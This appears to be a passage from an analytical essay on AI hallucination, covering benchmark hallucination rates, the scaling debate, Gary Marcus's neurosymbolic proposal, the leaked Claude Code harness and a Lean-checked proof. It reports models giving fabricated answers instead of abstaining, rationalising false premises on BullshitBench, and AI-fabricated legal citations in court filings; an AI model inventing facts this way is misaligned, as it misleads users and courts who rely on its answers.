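| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |

The published hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it lacks the right one. Gemini's rate is much higher than Opus's, although Gemini answered only slightly more of the questions wrongly and many more correctly. A model that got 90% of questions right, got 9% wrong and abstained on 1% would have a rate of 90%, though most users would be delighted with it.

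None of this helps the case for GPT-5.5, which gave wrong answers to far more questions than either rival. An OpenAI employee defended it in an online discussion, pointing out that the test gives no credit for hedged answers and doesn't allow web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. The employee also reported steady improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on an internal test, built from anonymised ChatGPT prompts that had previously caused hallucinations. That test may have the flaw that Davis found in Alexander's. If the prompts were ones GPT-5.2 had failed on, later models would tend to do better on them by chance alone, though the comparison is fairer if the failures came from an older model. The employee also advised checking anything important whenever the hallucination rate is above 1%, which concedes much of Marcus's claim about reliability.

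### Scores in late 2026

Google's models show the largest change on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50% in April 2026. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). If Artificial Analysis still defines the rate the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon chose to answer, it got at most about one in twenty wrong.

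The comparison isn't exact, because the November score comes from a revised version of the test. Abstaining may also have lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, which was 45%, compared with about 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the revised test and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two makes more things up.

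Anthropic's models did not improve in the same way over the spring. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a June blog post, lists hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, the same as for Opus 4.7, and 48% for Claude Fable 5. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that Fable 5 made more errors. If it got 59% of the questions right, it would have given wrong answers to about 20% of all the questions, the same share as Opus 4.7.

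AA-Omniscience is deliberately hard, so its scores are a poor guide to how models handle everyday questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every single time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. If a tester asked each question a hundred times and errors were random, a model that erred less than once in a thousand answers would get that score. Someone who asks once would be unlikely to see an error, but a company that runs the same query a million times a day would have hundreds to deal with.

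Harm can also grow while hallucination rates fall if people use the models more. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The count can't be converted to an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, but it shows that many users were not checking the citations.

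Marcus has become less definite about the trend. On 13 November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he conceded that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. His doubt is about returns on investment, and it could be correct even if the models become reliable enough for a careful user.

### Why the scores do not isolate scale

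The fall in Google's rate counts against a strong version of the reliability claim, but it is not evidence that scaling worked, because Google could have lowered the rate with a larger network, more training in declining to answer, or both. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's models, since the company did not disclose GPT-5.5's size, design or training data.

Developers do publish the sizes of open models, and arrowtsx compares two of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion and a rate of 28%. The post's title draws a general lesson from figures like these, although the two models come from different companies, which trained them differently. Each model also uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, about 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 40 billion for GLM-5.2, so by that measure they are nearly the same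 size.

A comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro comes closer to a controlled experiment, because Pro is the same model with more computing power spent on each answer. The Decoder reports their results on BullshitBench, a set of 100 plausible-sounding but nonsensical questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. Each question contains a false assumption, like the request for a biography mentioning Marcus's pet. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them and Pro on only about 35%. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, a company that ranks models, thinks that reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. He suspects that later training makes the difference, "at least after a certain size". The comparison varies only the computing power used to answer, so it doesn't show what a larger network or more training text would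 do.

DeepMind's Gopher experiment was better designed for that question, because its six models differed little except in size. The larger models had learned more facts but were no better at recognising which ones they lacked. GPT-5.5's record accuracy and rare abstentions fit this pattern, but the resemblance proves little because its size is unknown. To test the scaling claim on current models, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them all the same further training, and report right answers, errors and abstentions separately.

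## The neurosymbolic remedy and whether it has been adopted

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with an older kind of software that follows explicit rules and keeps explicit records, rather than making the networks larger.

### Rules that work on untried cases

Marcus explained symbol manipulation in Nautilus with the equation x = y + 2. The variables x and y can stand for any number, addition is an operation, and setting y to 12 is a binding. Given that binding, a program adds 2 and gets x = 14. It would handle y = 7,345,812 just as well, even if nobody had ever tried that number, because the rule applies to any value of y.

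Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, contrasted this with a simple neural network that has to learn from examples to copy binary numbers. All the training examples are even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the network learns to put a 0 in the last place. Given 1111, it typically outputs 1110, whereas a person would have seen that the task was copying. Marcus found that extra layers did not help. Today's language models can copy 1111, so the example is more useful for explaining his idea than for describing their failings.

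Looking up a fact is also an operation over a variable. "Return the nationality stored for person p" works the same way for an obscure person as for a famous one, if the database has an entry for both. A language model does worse on people who rarely appear in its training text. But such rules don't learn by themselves, which is why Marcus wants to keep the neural network.

### The four steps of 2020

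That combination is only the first of four steps in *The Next Decade in AI*:

1. A hybrid architecture, which joins learning from large amounts of data to symbol manipulation.
2. A large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid tends to escape from a broken bottle. The system would start with built-in frameworks for space, time and causality, and learn most of the rest.
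3. Reasoning, so that a system can infer that Plato was mortal from the rule that all humans are, without having to memorise it.
4. Cognitive models, Marcus's name here for world models, which keep track of the people and things in a particular situation as it changes.

The fourth step is the most relevant to hallucination. Marcus told GPT-2 that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". Meena, a Google chatbot, named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band and, one question later, as its least favourite. Each reply was plausible on its own, but Meena kept no lasting record of its preferences that could have ruled out the second.

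Marcus did not claim to know how to build all this. The largest attempt at the second step was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. It took thousands of person-years, and Marcus admitted that the payoff had "not been compelling". Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus concluded that hybrids might be necessary for robust AI but were "surely not sufficient".

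### One question, from parse to check

Suppose a user asks for the nationality of the actor who played Derek Smalls, the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*. In a hybrid system, the network translates the question into a query to find the person p who played Derek Smalls and return p's nationality. The database binds p to Harry Shearer and returns "American". The network might then draft a sentence containing "the British actor Harry Shearer", as the AI-written biography did. A rule compares the nationality in the draft with the one in the record, finds a mismatch and sends the draft back. The same rule would work for any actor in the database.

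This can still go wrong at the first stage. If the network writes a query for the nationality of the character, the database will return "English", and a draft that says so will pass the rule. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a real case in which Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's formal language. The result impressed the Cyc team until they saw that, among other mistakes, GPT-3 had written that the date was touching the object.

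The record may also be missing. A database with no entry for Marcus's pets doesn't show that he has none, so the system should reply that it doesn't know. A programmer again has to build in this abstention, or the network may invent a pet chicken.

Many questions people ask, such as whether Shearer's performance influenced later comedies, have no answer in any database. Rules of thumb can't safely supply the missing answers. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that such rules have exceptions, since not all people love their children, for example. A hybrid can therefore catch a draft that contradicts a record only if it has the right record and a correct parse.

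### Python as vindication

Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) that the industry had started to adopt his remedy without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 can write a short Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter is symbolic, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic, and he quotes the AI researcher François Chollet in support. When Marcus asked for crossword grids, ChatGPT, apparently working without code, listed "REACT" as a down answer where its grid spelled "RCRCT". o3 could produce proper grids quickly by using code.

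His main evidence was a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Marcus took it to show that scores without tools were levelling off as computing power grew, and that tools raised them dramatically. Comparing a model with and without tools is a good test of whether tools help. But the tools included more than Python, and an exam score doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer when it could have abstained.

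Marcus also conceded in the essay that o3 was worse than o1 on hallucinations. This is awkward for his claim that neurosymbolic systems are the remedy, because o3 is one of his examples of such a system. The result is not very surprising, though, because a Python interpreter does arithmetic exactly but contains no records of people's lives.

### The 3,167 lines in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traced the leak to a debugging file included in a routine update. Soon afterwards Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the code proved him right. He described a "3,167 line kernel called print.ts" at the tool's centre, which he said did pattern matching with an IF-THEN conditional of 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He argued that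 Anthropic had built it this way because a language model is too erratic for patterns that have to be right. He said Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

The numbers match those in *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a critical blog post about the leak, but in the post 3,167 lines is the length of a single function inside print.ts. The post reproduces a list of the function's tasks by a programmer who thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. The function runs the agent, responds when the user interrupts, handles rate limits and Amazon logins, loads plug-ins and switches between models. These are ordinary software tasks, and none of them involves checking facts or reasoning about the world.

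*Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the core of Claude Code in the file query.ts, which contains a loop of 1,729 lines. The file print.ts is not central to the tool. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a map of the source code, it handles the "--print" mode, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a way to run the tool non-interactively, for instance from a script. When a programmer opens Claude Code and types a request, the request does not go through print.ts.

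In the basic loop, the program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, the model replies with text or a request to use a tool, and the program runs any requested tool and adds the result to the conversation. The research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) does this in 18 lines, and the language model chooses every next step. Much of the extra code in query.ts shortens long conversations, recovers from errors and stops the model when it is making little progress.

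One feature of Claude Code does resemble what Marcus wants, because explicit code checks a neural network's work and can reject it. A user can require that the software's tests pass before a job finishes. When the model tries to stop, the program runs the tests. If they fail, the program adds the error message to the conversation and the model has to try again.

Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than a language model, but he misdescribes the file he chose as proof, and his claim about the cause of its success needs different evidence. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1.6% of the code is AI decision logic and the rest is harness. That figure gives his claim little support, because the model itself is not part of that code and a single line can call it. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's would require running an older model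 in the new harness and the new model in a much simpler one, and Marcus reports no such test.

### Is this what he asked for?

Many readers thought Marcus had lowered his standards. In an online discussion of the 2025 essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that it "looks like a surrender", because if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been winning since 2022. Marcus answered this kind of criticism in a post on X, *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning*, saying that he had always wanted to supplement deep learning, and that code interpreters, tool use and harnesses are supplements.

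Marcus's older texts show that he did not loosen his definition of a hybrid system after the fact. In 2018 he called deep learning "one tool among many". In 2020 he already counted Google Search as a hybrid, along with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an OpenAI robot hand that used a standard algorithm to solve Rubik's cubes.

But Marcus also wrote in the 2020 paper that, for Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, there was "no obvious way to connect them to more sophisticated systems for reasoning". Language models now routinely write programs and queries for such systems, so the hybrids he celebrates use a connection he didn't foresee. He claims only partial success, writing in the Claude Code essay that the first of the four steps "has already come to pass" and that the other three will follow in time. The year before, he had doubted that "bolting" an interpreter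 onto a language model was enough and suggested that leaving the language model at the core might be a mistake, but Claude Code still has a language model at its core.

The definition is also very broad. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church", and if it includes any network with ordinary software around it, almost every commercial system qualifies, including those that hallucinate a lot. Companies have adopted neurosymbolic AI in this broad sense, but that is little evidence of whether the remedy works.

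Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the neurosymbolic approach is wrong. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI, and that general methods which exploit more computing power have outperformed these attempts every time. In 2025 he said that the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Marcus had replied to the essay in 2020, arguing that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended, while common sense has to cope with situations nobody anticipated.

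Cyc is a good example of what Sutton warns against. A Python interpreter is a less clear example, because it contains no human theory of the subject and becomes more useful as the model gets better at writing programs. Marcus and Sutton disagree more sharply about a harness that tells the model how to organise its work. If Sutton is right, developers should be able to remove such instructions as models improve. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found some movement in the opposite direction. Claude Code leads its model through set phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, while OpenAI's Codex originally left the model to organise the work. Both performed well, but Codex has since added more structure.

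### Evidence that hybrids make fewer errors

The clearest numbers Marcus has cited come from robotics. In his newsletter, he described a 2026 experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University in which robot-control systems had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner failed 5% of the time, while the best purely neural model failed 66% of the time. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not encountered before, it failed 22% of the time and the neural models never succeeded. However, the experiment compared different systems rather than one model with and without a planner, and Marcus noted that the hybrid was purpose-built. The puzzle also has exact rules, which suit a planner, and involves no facts that a system could make up.

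The LaMDA experiment of 2022 is more relevant to factual claims. It supports Marcus's view that outside tools help, but these tools improved the largest model's grounding less than further training of the network did.

### Proofs and other claims

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how well symbolic checking can work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. If a model invents a lemma it can't prove, Lean rejects the proof, so none of Claude's mistakes could survive in the final version. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that is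 a far smaller job than checking the proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also gave much of the credit to Lean, which he described as a symbolic system, and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people built over several years. Mathlib is close to Marcus's second step for one field, and it fits awkwardly with Sutton's argument because it consists of explicit human knowledge.

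Marcus did not present the proof as a general cure. He wrote that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere, and that mathlib would presumably be of little use in biology, business or robotics. Software is a partial exception because programmers can write tests, but a program can pass its tests and still contain bugs.

Most factual claims can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Where Harry Shearer was born doesn't follow from axioms, so a checker needs a record of it, and whoever made the record may have got it wrong. Some claims are easier to check. A program could look up every case that a legal brief cites and flag any that don't exist, which would catch many of the fabrications now reaching American courts. But a brief that cites only real cases could still misstate what the judges decided, and whether a case supports the lawyer's argument is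 a question of interpretation.
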